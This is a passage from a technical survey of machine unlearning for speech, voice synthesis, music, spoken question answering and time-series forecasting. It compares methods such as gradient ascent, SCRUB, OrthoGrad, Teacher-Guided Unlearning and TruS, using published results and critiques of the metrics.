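Koudounas and colleagues rank the methods by a new score, the Global Unlearning Metric (GUM), which combines three quantities. Utility, $U$, compares test F1 with the retrained model's. Efficacy, $E$, uses the attack scores $m$ of the unlearned ($u$), retrained ($R$) and original ($o$) models. Efficiency, $T$, compares the unlearning time $t_u$ with the retraining time $t_R$:

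$$U = 1 - |F_R - F_u|, \qquad E = 1 - \left(\frac{m_u - m_R}{m_o - m_R}\right)^2, \qquad T = 1 - \frac{\log(t_u + 1)}{\log(t_R + 1)}$$

With equal weights, GUM is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{GUM} = \frac{3\,UET}{ET + UT + UE}$$

Additional rules keep $E$ between 0 and 1. $E$ is 0 if the attack does at least as well on the unlearned model as on the original, or if unlearning overshoots the retrained model's score by at least the original gap.

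GUM combines efficacy, efficiency and utility because leaving out any one of them would make a useless solution score best. The untouched original model would score best without efficacy, the retrained model without efficiency, and a model that guesses at random without utility. GUM uses a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero, so the original and retrained models both get 0. An older score, NoMUS, averages accuracy and resistance to the attack, and it gives the original model 0.717 on SLURP*.

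But a method that has forgotten little can still score well on GUM. On SLURP* with HuBERT, gradient ascent ranked above light bad teaching. In the table below, $U$ and $E$ are calculated from the published scores, and $T$ is inferred from the published GUM.

| | Forget F1 | Attack score | Speedup over retraining | $U$ | $E$ | $T$ | GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.959 | 0.587 | 1,654× | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.587 |
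| Bad teaching, light | 0.907 | 0.558 | 58× | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.578 |
| Retrained model | 0.715 | 0.492 | 1× | | | | 0 |

Light bad teaching closed 45 per cent of the gap in attack scores and gradient ascent only 21 per cent. The square in the formula for $E$ turns that 21 per cent into an efficacy of 0.38, and the rest of gradient ascent's score comes from its speed, since it processes only the forget set. Measuring time in hours instead of seconds would also change the scores, because the ratio of the two logarithms in $T$ depends on the unit.

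GUM also gives little penalty for damage to the model's performance. On Italian with XLS-R 53, gradient ascent had the highest GUM, 0.766, although its test F1 was 0.590, compared with 0.784 for the retrained model. On Fluent Speech Commands, the score is close to noise because the attack scores of the original and retrained models differ by only 0.004 or 0.005. With HuBERT, gradient ascent exactly matched the retrained model's F1 on the forget set but got a GUM of 0 because its attack score was 0.003 above the original's. CF-k left the forget-set F1 at 1.000 and got the highest GUM, 0.642.

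Gradient ascent had the highest GUM in the other nine pairings, and Koudounas and colleagues conclude that it remains one of the most well-rounded methods. In the image benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, it never reached the best group on accuracy or privacy. This difference between speech and images may be partly because the image rankings did not count speed. The learning rates in UnSLU-BENCH were also very low, which limits how much damage gradient ascent can do.

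### Two networks, one set of Italian recordings

NegGrad+ gave very different results on Italian depending on the network. Forget-set F1 fell to 0.001 on XLS-R 128, far below the retrained model's 0.568, but stayed at 0.936 on XLS-R 53, well above the retrained model's 0.736. XLS-R 128 still scored 0.658 on the test set, so its failure was specific to the forgotten speakers. Its attack score rose to 0.932, which means anyone running the attack could easily tell whose data the developer had deleted.

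Both networks are transformers with 300 million parameters, according to *ITALIC* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2023), so the contrast between them is little evidence about the inductive biases of different architectures. They differ in their starting weights, which also favour some solutions over others. XLS-R 53 had already learned to transcribe Italian, so it may rely more on the words and less on the speaker's voice.

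However, Koudounas and colleagues chose the learning rate for each pairing by its GUM, so the rates differ too. Adding the German and French results shows how much this may matter:

| Network and language | Learning rate | Forget F1, original | Forget F1, retrained | Forget F1, after NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R 128, Italian | 0.000001 | 0.894 | 0.568 | 0.001 |
| XLS-R 128, French | 0.000001 | 0.572 | 0.460 | 0.008 |
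| XLS-R 128, German | 0.0000005 | 0.841 | 0.529 | 0.567 |
| XLS-R 53, Italian | 0.0000005 | 1.000 | 0.736 | 0.936 |
| XLS-R 53, French | 0.0000005 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.943 |
| XLS-R 53, German | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.878 |

XLS-R 128 failed at the higher learning rate but came close to the retrained model at the lower one, though in a different language. XLS-R 53 did not fail at either rate. Both the network and the learning rate seem to matter. In the two failed cases the GUM was 0, so the other two learning rates cannot have scored better, and the choice among the three was arbitrary. It is unknown whether the other rates caused too little or too much forgetting.

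Five other methods used the same learning rate for both networks on Italian, so their results are a fairer comparison. All five lowered forget-set F1 more on XLS-R 128. Bad teaching, for example, closed 78 per cent of the memorization gap on XLS-R 128 and 58 per cent on XLS-R 53. SCRUB overshot on XLS-R 128, ending at 0.357, and hardly changed XLS-R 53, which stayed at 0.990. But SCRUB also cut XLS-R 128's test score from 0.688 to 0.442, and the same learning rate caused no similar drop in German or French. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the Italian drop could come from a single unstable run.

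Even the matched comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because XLS-R 53 also fitted its training data better, with a forget-set F1 of 1.000 against 0.894. The experiment on training length suggests that a closer fit makes unlearning harder. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary one property of the model at a time. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) does this for entanglement. It keeps the datasets and the unlearning algorithm the same and compares models that differ in how much structure the knowledge to be forgotten shares with the rest of the model's knowledge. Nobody has published a similar experiment on removing speakers.

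### Removing speakers from emotion recognition

Two other studies removed people's recordings from models that predict how a speaker feels. A voice can reveal a person's mental health, so these recordings are especially sensitive.

*Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2025) adapts SISA, the sharding scheme described earlier. The adapted version, SISA++, differs only in that it averages the weights of the shards' models into a single model instead of taking a vote among them. Prediction therefore takes less compute. SISA++ also works for numerical outputs, although ordinary SISA can handle those by averaging the models' predictions.

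The experiments used CREMA-D, which has 7,442 recordings of 91 people expressing six emotions, and E-DAIC, a set of clinical interviews for estimating depression severity. Chetia Phukan and colleagues split the data into four or eight shards and removed one or two people. With the best combination of audio features and network, accuracy on CREMA-D fell from 77.7 per cent before the deletion to between 71.4 and 72.8 per cent with SISA, and to between 73.5 and 75.4 per cent with SISA++.

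Removing one person out of 91 should hardly affect accuracy. The drop more likely comes from training each model on a quarter or an eighth of the data, but this can't be confirmed without scores for the sharded systems before deletion. The size of SISA++'s advantage over SISA is also uncertain. Six of the 15 accuracies listed for SISA++ on CREMA-D with four shards and one person removed are identical to those for SISA with two people removed, which suggests a copying error.

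Sharding still removes a person's influence exactly, so nobody needs to test the deletion with an attack. But deletion takes little compute only if the developer assigns recordings to shards by speaker. Chetia Phukan and colleagues say each user's data belongs to a single shard, but for CREMA-D they mention only an 80:20 split between training and test data and don't say whether it separates speakers. If it doesn't, the test set may include other recordings of the deleted person.

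Ren and colleagues, whose comparison of standard methods on Italian emotional speech appeared earlier, mainly wanted to unlearn without the retain set. A company may have deleted its training data or may not be allowed to share them. Gradient ascent and random labelling can run on the forget set alone, but nothing then protects the rest of the model's knowledge. Ren and colleagues add two safeguards:

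- **Adversarial examples.** For each deleted recording, the method makes 20 slightly altered copies, each designed to make the model recognise a different, wrong emotion. It then trains the model to give those answers for the copies. The copies resemble real recordings of those emotions in the network's internal representation, so they act as substitutes for the missing retain set.
- **Elastic weights.** A penalty, $\sum_k F_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$, discourages changes to important weights. Here $\theta_k^*$ is the original value of weight $k$, and $F_k$ is an estimate of its importance.

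Training stops once the score on the deleted recordings falls below chance, which is 0.143. The scores below are for Wav2Vec 2.0, on the same measure as in the earlier comparison:

| Model | 10 removed: deleted | 10 removed: test | 100 removed: deleted | 100 removed: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.857 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Retrained | 0.857 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.891 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.071 | 0.726 | 0.106 | 0.197 |
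| Random labelling | 0.000 | 0.672 | 0.104 | 0.475 |
| Random labelling with both safeguards | 0.000 | 0.871 | 0.139 | 0.702 |

The safeguards help, and they gave similar improvements with HuBERT and on a second dataset, in English. But the stopping rule sets the wrong target for sample unlearning. With ten recordings removed, the original and retrained models both scored 0.857 on those recordings, so by this measure there was nothing to forget. With 100 removed, the original model scored only 4 points above the retrained model on the deleted recordings. The safeguarded method ended 82 points below the retrained model on them and lost 20 points of test performance.

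The results for gradient ascent also help explain its high rank in UnSLU-BENCH, where it was run cautiously, for one pass over the forget set, and often changed little. Ren and colleagues ran it until the model failed on the deleted recordings, and test performance fell almost to chance when they removed 100 recordings. Both studies used Wav2Vec 2.0 on speech, so the type of data cannot explain the difference in results.

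## Speech recognition, voice synthesis, music and spoken questions

The speech models discussed so far choose one label for each recording. Speech recognisers, voice synthesisers and music generators produce a sequence of words or sounds, so some unlearning methods designed for images need changes or do not run at all. Unlearning requests are also less clear, because someone who asks a company to forget their voice may want it to delete their recordings or may want its models to stop transcribing or imitating their speech. Retraining without the recordings meets the first request, but the models can usually still transcribe or imitate the person.

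### Making a speech recogniser fail on one person

The standard measure for transcription is the word error rate (WER), the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. A lower WER means a more accurate transcription.

In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) tried to raise this error for only one person, arguing that some people may not want a system to transcribe them. They used Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of OpenAI's speech recogniser, and LibriSpeech, a collection of 1,000 hours of read English. The forget set was nine tenths of one speaker's recordings, and they kept the rest for testing. The retain set was only a tenth of the other training recordings, since developers often lack a model's full training data.

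Their method, OrthoGrad, repeats five steps:

1. Compute the average gradient $g_u$ of the loss on a batch from the forget set.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each of $k$ recordings from the retain set.
3. Find perpendicular directions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ of length 1 that span these $k$ gradients.
4. Remove the part of $g_u$ that lies along them: $g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle g_u, q_i \rangle\, q_i$.
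5. Change the weights so that the loss rises along $g_u^{\perp}$, and combine this with ordinary training on the retained batch.

A small step at right angles to a recording's gradient hardly changes the loss on that recording. Methods that use only the average gradient of the batch give weaker protection, because the loss can rise on one recording and fall on another while the average stays the same. OrthoGrad also limits the changes to small added matrices (LoRA). The word error rates below, in per cent, are averages over five speakers, with a separate unlearning run for each:

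| Method | Forget set | Same speaker, unseen recordings | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 13.4 | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 77.1 | 94.9 | 85.9 |
| SCRUB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GDR-GMA (projects average gradients) | 93.3 | 94.8 | 32.5 |
| OrthoGrad | 96.2 | 98.5 | 14.0 |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB made the model useless for nearly everyone, which Shamsian and colleagues attribute to conflict between the forget and retain gradients. When they projected OrthoGrad's gradient against the average retained gradient, without LoRA or retain-set training, the error on the speaker's unseen recordings was only 64 per cent and varied widely between speakers, compared with 96 per cent when they used separate retained gradients.

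SCRUB had done well on a similar image task in the same study, cutting a ResNet18's accuracy on one ImageNet class from 92 to 0.5 per cent while lowering test accuracy by only 0.3 points. The speech task also used a different network and loss, so SCRUB's failure there has several possible causes. One may be that Whisper predicts each token from the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of a transcript. The speech comparison did not include two other image methods, DUCK and SCAR. They move the features of forgotten examples towards the centre of another class, but transcripts do not belong to classes.

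OrthoGrad achieved what its designers wanted, but retraining would have produced a quite different result. The original Whisper made as many errors on the forget set as on the test set, so there is no sign that it had memorised these recordings. A model trained without them would probably still transcribe the speaker with an error of about 10 per cent. For random photographs, Shamsian and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to the original model's test accuracy. By that rule, Whisper needed no unlearning. For speech, they used a different rule and continued until the error on the forget set reached 75 per cent.

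### Removing a speaker's traces but still transcribing them

The second goal is to treat a forgotten speaker like someone the model has never heard. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, from October 2026, tests this with HuBERT, fine-tuned to transcribe 100 people from VCTK, a collection of read English. The forget set contains five of these people, and another eight serve as new speakers for testing. The researchers also held back a tenth of the forgotten speakers' recordings to test whether the model still recognised a voice in recordings it had not trained on.

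They first looked for the part of the network that stores this information. In the earliest layers, a membership inference attack identified the forgotten speakers with over 80 per cent accuracy even in the retrained model, which was never trained on their voices. The attack must therefore have picked up ordinary differences between voices. At the sixth layer, its accuracy was 75 per cent on the original model but only 52 per cent on the retrained one, so that difference comes from training on those speakers.

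Their method, SAID, therefore works on the sixth layer. The researchers attach a small speaker classifier to it and train only the classifier, which gives an embedding (a list of numbers that describes the voice) for each recording. They then group the forgotten speakers' embeddings into clusters. Finally, they train the network to move each forgotten recording's embedding $z$ away from the centre $c$ of its cluster by minimising

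$$\text{softplus}\left(\frac{\cos(z, c) - m}{\tau}\right)$$

where softplus is a smooth function that rises with its input, and $m$ and $\tau$ are settings. At the same time, the network continues to learn transcription from the retained speakers. The table gives results in per cent. The attack and the error for forgotten speakers both use recordings held back from training.

| Model | WER, retained speakers | WER, forgotten speakers | WER, new speakers | Attack on forgotten speakers |
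|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.75 | 8.90 | 7.69 | 60.1 |
| Retrained | 7.43 | 11.05 | 7.06 | 52.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.91 | 99.61 | 6.57 | 64.4 |
| Random labelling | 6.91 | 7.60 | 6.64 | 47.6 |
| Bad teaching | 6.98 | 7.86 | 6.47 | 53.4 |
| SCRUB | 6.79 | 99.56 | 6.33 | 43.0 |
| DUCK | 7.07 | 8.90 | 6.96 | 58.9 |
| SAID | 7.60 | 9.55 | 7.30 | 52.6 |

Retraining raised the error on the forgotten speakers by only about two points. A recogniser learns how words sound from everyone in its training data, so it can transcribe people who aren't in that data, and removing five of 100 speakers reduces this ability only a little. The second goal therefore matches the result of retraining, whereas the errors after gradient ascent and SCRUB were more than 88 points away from the retrained model's. A model that fails on one person's new recordings but not on other people's must be able to distinguish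 that person's voice. The attack worked better after gradient ascent than on the original model, which is another case of the Streisand effect.

SAID matched the retrained model's attack score almost exactly, but its advantage over older methods is small. Bad teaching, which came from image classification, was within 0.7 points of the retrained model's score. SAID came closer to the retrained model's error on the forgotten speakers, but moved only about 30 per cent of the way there from the original model's error. With five forgotten speakers and no reported variation between runs, these differences between methods could be due to chance.

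Gradient ascent and SCRUB did not worsen results for other speakers here, unlike SCRUB and NegGrad+ on Whisper. Every method also trained on the retained speakers' transcripts, so "gradient ascent" was a form of NegGrad+. It also acted on the speaker embedding instead of the transcript. The embedding made it possible to use DUCK as well, because speakers, unlike transcripts, can serve as classes.

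These two speech recognition experiments differ in aim as well as method. In *Position*'s terms, OrthoGrad suppresses an output, while SAID aims to remove the influence of data. A third possible target is the content of the recordings. In *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, Liu (2025) measured how much recognisers built on language models memorise their training examples, and reports that an efficient method removed memorised LibriSpeech data while balancing privacy and performance well.

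### Why deleting recordings does not stop voice cloning

In voice synthesis, deleting data and removing an ability differ much more. A zero-shot synthesiser takes a text and a few seconds of someone's speech, then reads the text aloud in that person's voice. It can do this for people who were never in its training data, so deleting someone's recordings does not necessarily remove its ability to imitate them.

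In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that retraining a speech synthesiser without certain speakers' recordings barely reduced its ability to imitate them. They trained VoiceBox, a synthesiser designed at Meta, on 50,000 hours of English speech and chose ten speakers to forget. A separate speaker-recognition model scored how similar the generated voice was to the sample being imitated, with 1 as the highest possible score. For the ten speakers, the original model scored 0.708 and a model retrained without their recordings scored 0.687.

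A synthesiser that cannot imitate the chosen speakers is further from the retrained model than the original is, so it fails by the strict definition of unlearning. But stopping the imitation is a reasonable aim for someone worried about fraud, and should be judged by a different standard. The synthesiser succeeds if its output has low similarity to the chosen speakers' voices, its words are correct, and its imitation of everyone else is unchanged.

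Standard methods also did badly by this criterion. Gradient ascent lowered similarity for the forgotten speakers to 0.402, but it also lowered similarity for other speakers from 0.649 to 0.437 and roughly tripled their word error rate. A method based on the same idea as SCRUB reached a similarity of 0.179, but the share of wrong words in the forgotten speakers' generated speech rose from 2 to 47 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to produce noise instead of a different voice, because its internal representations entangle voice and words.

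### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Their own method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), gives the model a specific alternative. It relies on the fact that VoiceBox can also read a text without a voice sample, in which case the voice depends on the random noise from which generation starts. For each forgotten recording:

1. A frozen copy of the original model receives only the text and reads it in a random voice.
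2. The copy in training receives the same text together with the forgotten person's voice sample.
3. Training pushes the second copy towards the speech that the first one produced.

The model trains as usual for all other speakers. The total loss weights forgetting at 0.8 and retaining at 0.2. The model learns to ignore the voice sample when it comes from a forgotten speaker.

TGU resembles bad teaching, except that its teacher produces the right words and lacks only the voice sample, whereas an untrained teacher would produce noise. The target therefore has the same content in a different voice. That voice varies each time, because a fixed change could be reversible. If the model always raised the pitch, for example, someone could lower it to recover the original voice.

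An easier version, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), uses a real recording of another person as the target. Nobody has recordings of two people saying the same words with the same timing, so SGU joins a recording to be forgotten to one of someone else and trains the model to fill in the second part. This removes much of the surrounding sound that VoiceBox normally uses as context.

| Model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | WER, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | WER, other speakers |
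|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 | 2.3% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 2.6% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |

A similarity of 0.169 is close to the usual score for recordings of two different people. Human listeners' average rating for how closely the generated voice matched the forgotten speaker also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. Listeners rated the sound quality for these speakers somewhat lower than the original model's.

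Kim and colleagues also ran TGU on a speaker who had never been in the training data, and similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. The original model had already been trained without that person, so there was no data to delete and TGU can only have suppressed an ability.

The method transferred less well to other synthesisers. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, adapted it to StyleTTS2, and Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, adapted it to F5-TTS. The table shows voice similarity before and after:

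| Synthesiser | Speakers removed | Removed speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| F5-TTS | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| StyleTTS2 | 15 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.81 |
| StyleTTS2 | 100 | 0.88 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.79 |

The StyleTTS2 scores use a different scale, on which speech in an unrelated voice scores about 0.63. Even allowing for this, the method only partly suppressed the chosen voices, and with 100 speakers, removed and retained voices barely differed. All three cases had the same modality and task, so the synthesiser, the training data or the implementation must explain the different results. On StyleTTS2, for instance, the method changed only one module of the network.

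Lertpetchpun and colleagues also found that speakers from the training data were harder to suppress than new ones. They measured how well similarity scores separated retained from removed speakers, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With a single speaker removed, their best method scored 0.95 if that person was in the training data and 0.99 if not, so training on someone's voice seems to make a small difference. They call the task "poisoning" to distinguish it from unlearning.

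### When a second person asks

In practice, people ask for their voices to be removed one at a time, and a company that has deleted the first person's recordings cannot use them again when the second person asks. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that TGU fails in this situation. On VoiceBox, TGU lowered the first speaker's similarity score from 0.721 to 0.164. After the second request, the score rose back to 0.612, although nobody had trained the model on that voice again.

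The retaining loss causes this because it trains the model to copy voice samples from everyone else, and that ability extends to the forgotten speaker unless something counteracts it. Training a zero-shot synthesiser on any voice helps it copy all voices, whereas training a classifier on the retained classes does not normally teach it a deleted class.

Two remedies from image generation did not solve the problem. One penalises large changes to the weights, and the other changes only the weights that matter most for the current request. With TGU as the base method, the first speaker's similarity after three requests was 0.638 with the first remedy and 0.553 with the second. Both remedies kept the model reasonably good at imitating other people, which contributed to the problem.

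Kim, Kang and colleagues propose CORTIS, which also starts by selecting weights, giving priority to those that matter for the current speaker but not for earlier requests or retained voices. It then stores the main directions in which each request changed the weights and removes those directions from later updates. After three requests, similarity was 0.172, 0.148 and 0.124 for the three forgotten speakers, and it stayed below 0.2 for every forgotten speaker after five requests. Without the second step, the first two speakers' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397. A drawback was that similarity for other people fell from 0.649 to 0.557.

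### Steering the model without training

TruS, the method that Lee, Shin and Lee introduce, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activations while it generates speech. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer passes on. The method needs one recording of the person who opts out:

1. Average the activations for 30 other speakers, at every layer and every step of generation.
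2. Subtract this average from the activation for the person who opted out, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $S$ that represents what is distinctive about the voice.
3. Select the layers and steps where the person's activation differs most from the average.
4. At those points, replace the activation $X$ with $X - 1.2\,(X \cdot S)\,S$.

The last step is nearly the same as the training-free version of Pathak and Das's method for classifiers. It transfers easily because it requires only activations and a direction, and it works with any type of output.

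On F5-TTS, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data, while the word error rate changed little, from 3.36 to 3.25 per cent. For people outside the training data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488 and the word error rate rose from 2.03 to 3.26 per cent. The method needed no training, whereas TGU took 430 hours on the same synthesiser. TGU had already handled people outside the training data on VoiceBox, although Lee and colleagues say that earlier methods cannot.

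The remaining similarity is high. Kim, Kang and colleagues count anything above 0.32 as a failure to forget, based on how similar real speakers are to one another, although that limit may not suit other recordings. In a further test on emotional speech, TruS preserved the emotion and lowered similarity from 0.217 to 0.131, but the low starting score means F5-TTS was hardly imitating those voices even without TruS.

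TruS also depends on recognizing when a voice sample comes from someone who opted out. Its scores for other speakers are those of the original model, so they hold only if this recognition is never wrong. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a simple filter that compared each sample with the forgotten speakers' recordings, using a speaker-recognition model's default threshold. The filter wrongly flagged so many other people as forgotten speakers that similarity for retained voices fell from 0.87 to 0.63. A better threshold might help, but a company using TruS would still need to keep a voice profile of everyone who asked to be forgotten. Anyone who has the model's weights can also run it without the steering.

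### Music generation

Musicians who object to the use of their work as training data raise the same question about data and abilities. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied two standard unlearning methods to MusicGen-small, a transformer that generates music from a text description, one sound token at a time. The forget set was about 500 tracks from Pond5, a music library that supplied part of the training data. They checked for damage to the model using MusicCaps, a collection that was not in the training data.

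They measured Fréchet audio distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real music are more alike, and scored how well the music fits its description.

| Model | Distance, Pond5 | Fit to text, Pond5 | Distance, MusicCaps | Fit to text, MusicCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.334 | 0.349 | 4.905 | 0.280 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.866 | 0.351 | 9.458 | 0.226 |
| Random labelling | 3.875 | 0.320 | 9.933 | 0.239 |

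The distance roughly doubled on the music the model should still handle well, but rose by only 16 per cent on the music it was supposed to forget. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not effective when applied directly to music generation. However, they describe both methods as using only the forget set, and methods without a retaining loss cause similar damage on images and speech. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about methods that include such a loss.

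The small change on Pond5 is harder to interpret. Five hundred tracks are a small part of 20,000 hours of training music, so a model retrained without them would probably score about the same as the original on both measures. The distance also compares whole collections, so if the random targets came from other Pond5 tracks, the model would still learn to produce Pond5 music and the distance would stay low, even if every link between a description and its track were gone. Neither measure tests whether the model can reproduce a particular melody, which is what a copyright owner would want to know. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers first need to decide what a music model should forget, since a protected melody is hard to separate from a general style.

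### Questions about private facts

A model that answers spoken questions can memorise both voices and facts. In September 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* tested how well unlearning methods developed for text models remove such facts. The test model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts speech and text, fine-tuned on spoken questions about some 800 invented people. A thousand questions were about private details, such as phone numbers and salaries, and another thousand about harmless ones, such as hobbies. The test used the same questions in different synthetic voices.

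Here, deleting the data has the same result as removing the ability. A model can't work out an invented phone number from other people's numbers, so it should get the number wrong if it never saw it. After 40 passes over the training data, the original model answered 49.4 per cent of the private questions correctly, compared with 0.7 per cent for the retrained model.

Besides gradient ascent, the study tests three methods:

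- **Task arithmetic** fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on the private data only, then subtracts a fraction of the resulting weight change from the model in use.
- **Safety fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to private questions with a refusal.
- **Direct preference optimisation** trains it to prefer the refusal to the private answer.

Each method can run for longer or at greater strength, so the fairest comparison is at a similar level of leakage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a general test of speech and audio understanding in the last column:

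| Model | Private questions | Harmless questions | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Retrained | 0.7 | 70.4 | 58.7 |
| Gradient ascent, 15 passes | 9.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 20 passes | 2.4 | 53.2 | 58.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 8.5 | 50.4 | 61.5 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 7.9 | 43.7 | 63.7 |
| Preference optimisation | 8.6 | 53.7 | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the private answers with little loss of accuracy on harmless questions, but removing the last few did more damage. Reducing leakage from 9.7 to 2.4 per cent lowered accuracy on harmless questions by another nine points, to 17 points below the retrained model. Five more passes brought leakage down to 1.0 per cent and accuracy on harmless questions to 37.0. The private and harmless questions concern the same people and have similar wording, and the study found that a text version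 of Qwen represents them similarly. Scores on the general test, which has little in common with either, hardly changed. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from related facts than from sound. Task arithmetic does not account for the overlap, whereas the QR-Erase method of Lizzo and Heck removes shared directions before subtracting anything.

The forgetting also carried over to new voices, so the methods did more than block particular recordings. The study describes spoken questions as harder than text but doesn't compare them with typed questions, so the effect of using speech instead of text is unknown.

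Gradient ascent performed best here, which is surprising given its poor results on photographs and music. This experiment used a learning rate of one millionth and allowed only 0.14 per cent of the weights to change. The music experiment used a learning rate a hundred times as high. The cautious settings may explain more of the difference than the type of sound does.

How strongly the model had memorised the data mattered less here than in the voice assistant experiment, where NegGrad+ almost stopped working after long training. When the question-answering model had trained for 20 passes instead of 40, it answered 19.5 per cent of the private questions correctly. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.9 per cent, and the model lost eight points on harmless questions, compared with 12 for the model trained for 40 passes. NegGrad+ had only one pass in the voice assistant experiment, while gradient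 ascent could continue here until the answers were gone. Stopping too early may therefore explain part of the apparent resistance of well-memorised data.

The two safety methods teach the model to decline, but the private facts may still be in its weights. After gradient ascent or task arithmetic, the model still tries to answer but gives wrong or invented details. Singh and Kurmi (2026), in *Selective Capability Unlearning in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, found that when a voice assistant writes its output step by step, suppressing an intent can leave the later steps intact, so anyone who supplies the intent can still get the details that follow it.

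## Forecasting models: deleting an interval when training windows overlap

A forecasting model learns from overlapping windows of one long record, such as hourly traffic on a road, so a single measurement appears in many training examples. A developer may have to delete part of the record because a sensor was faulty or a patient asks for it. *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning methods for images and text do not transfer directly to this task. Overlapping windows make gradient ascent destructive, and random labelling has no natural wrong label when the model predicts a curve.

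### Which windows a deletion affects

Suppose each window has $l$ past values as input and $h$ future values as its target. If $t$ is the position of the first target value, the window covers positions $t-l$ to $t+h-1$. A developer deletes $m$ consecutive values, at positions $a$ to $a+m-1$. The window contains at least one of them if it ends at $a$ or later and begins at $a+m-1$ or earlier:

$$t+h-1 \ge a \quad \text{and} \quad t-l \le a+m-1$$

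So $t$ can take any value from $a-h+1$ to $a+m+l-1$, and the number of affected windows is

$$m+l+h-1$$

This assumes that there is a window at every possible position and that the deletion is not close to either end of the record.

A model that reads 96 hours of electricity demand and forecasts the next 24 trains on 120-hour windows. If a meter was faulty for ten hours, deleting those hours affects 10 + 120 − 1 = 129 windows. A year of hourly data has 8,760 values and 8,641 such windows, so deleting 0.1 per cent of the values removes 1.5 per cent of the training examples. Ten faulty hours at least five days apart would affect 1,200 windows, because no window would contain two of them.

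For a single value, the formula gives $l+h$ windows. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025) reach the same count in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*. They study differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one record. They point out that standard privacy calculations underestimate the leak if they don't account for the same value appearing in several windows.

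Shi and colleagues use all the affected windows as the forget set, including the 96 that gave the model deleted values only as input. A looser reading of the request would include only the 33 windows with a deleted value in the target.

The ten faulty hours account for 8 per cent of the values in this forget set. Each hour appears in 120 of the 129 windows, which makes 1,200 of the 15,480 values. The other 92 per cent are measurements that nobody asked to delete, and many of them also appear in retained windows.

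### Why gradient ascent damages neighbouring windows

If hours 1001 to 1010 are faulty, the last affected window covers hours 1010 to 1129, and the next window covers hours 1011 to 1130. The model should forget the first of these windows and keep the second, although they share 119 of their 120 values. Gradient ascent on the first therefore trains the model to forecast hours 1106 to 1129 badly, while the developer still needs a good forecast for hours 1107 to 1130.

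A small gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ on a forgotten window $f$ changes the loss on a retained window $r$ by approximately

$$\eta \; \nabla L(r) \cdot \nabla L(f)$$

The product is large and positive if the same weight changes raise both losses. For two windows one hour apart, it is often almost as large as for two copies of the same window, so the retained forecast gets worse nearly as fast as the forgotten one. The effect should be strongest in smooth series, where each value is close to the one before and a shift of one hour changes the input less. NegGrad+ also trains on the retained window, but this partly cancels the forgetting.

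The loss function can also make gradient ascent unstable. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to each of the network's raw outputs never exceeds 1 in size, however wrong the model is. Forecasting models usually train with squared error, $(\hat{y}-y)^2$, whose gradient, $2(\hat{y}-y)$, grows with the error. Each step of gradient ascent then makes the next step larger, so the error can grow exponentially. An image model that estimates a number can also train with squared error, so this problem comes from the task rather than the modality. Ye (2026) reports in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* that plain gradient ascent diverged in every test on forecasts of US share-price volatility.

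### Sharding by time

Sharding avoids gradient ascent, but overlapping windows can remove the advantage of retraining only some of the models. If the developer had assigned the 8,641 windows at random to ten shards and trained a model on each, the probability that a particular shard contained none of the 129 affected windows would be $0.9^{129}$, or about one in 800,000. All ten models would therefore almost certainly need retraining.

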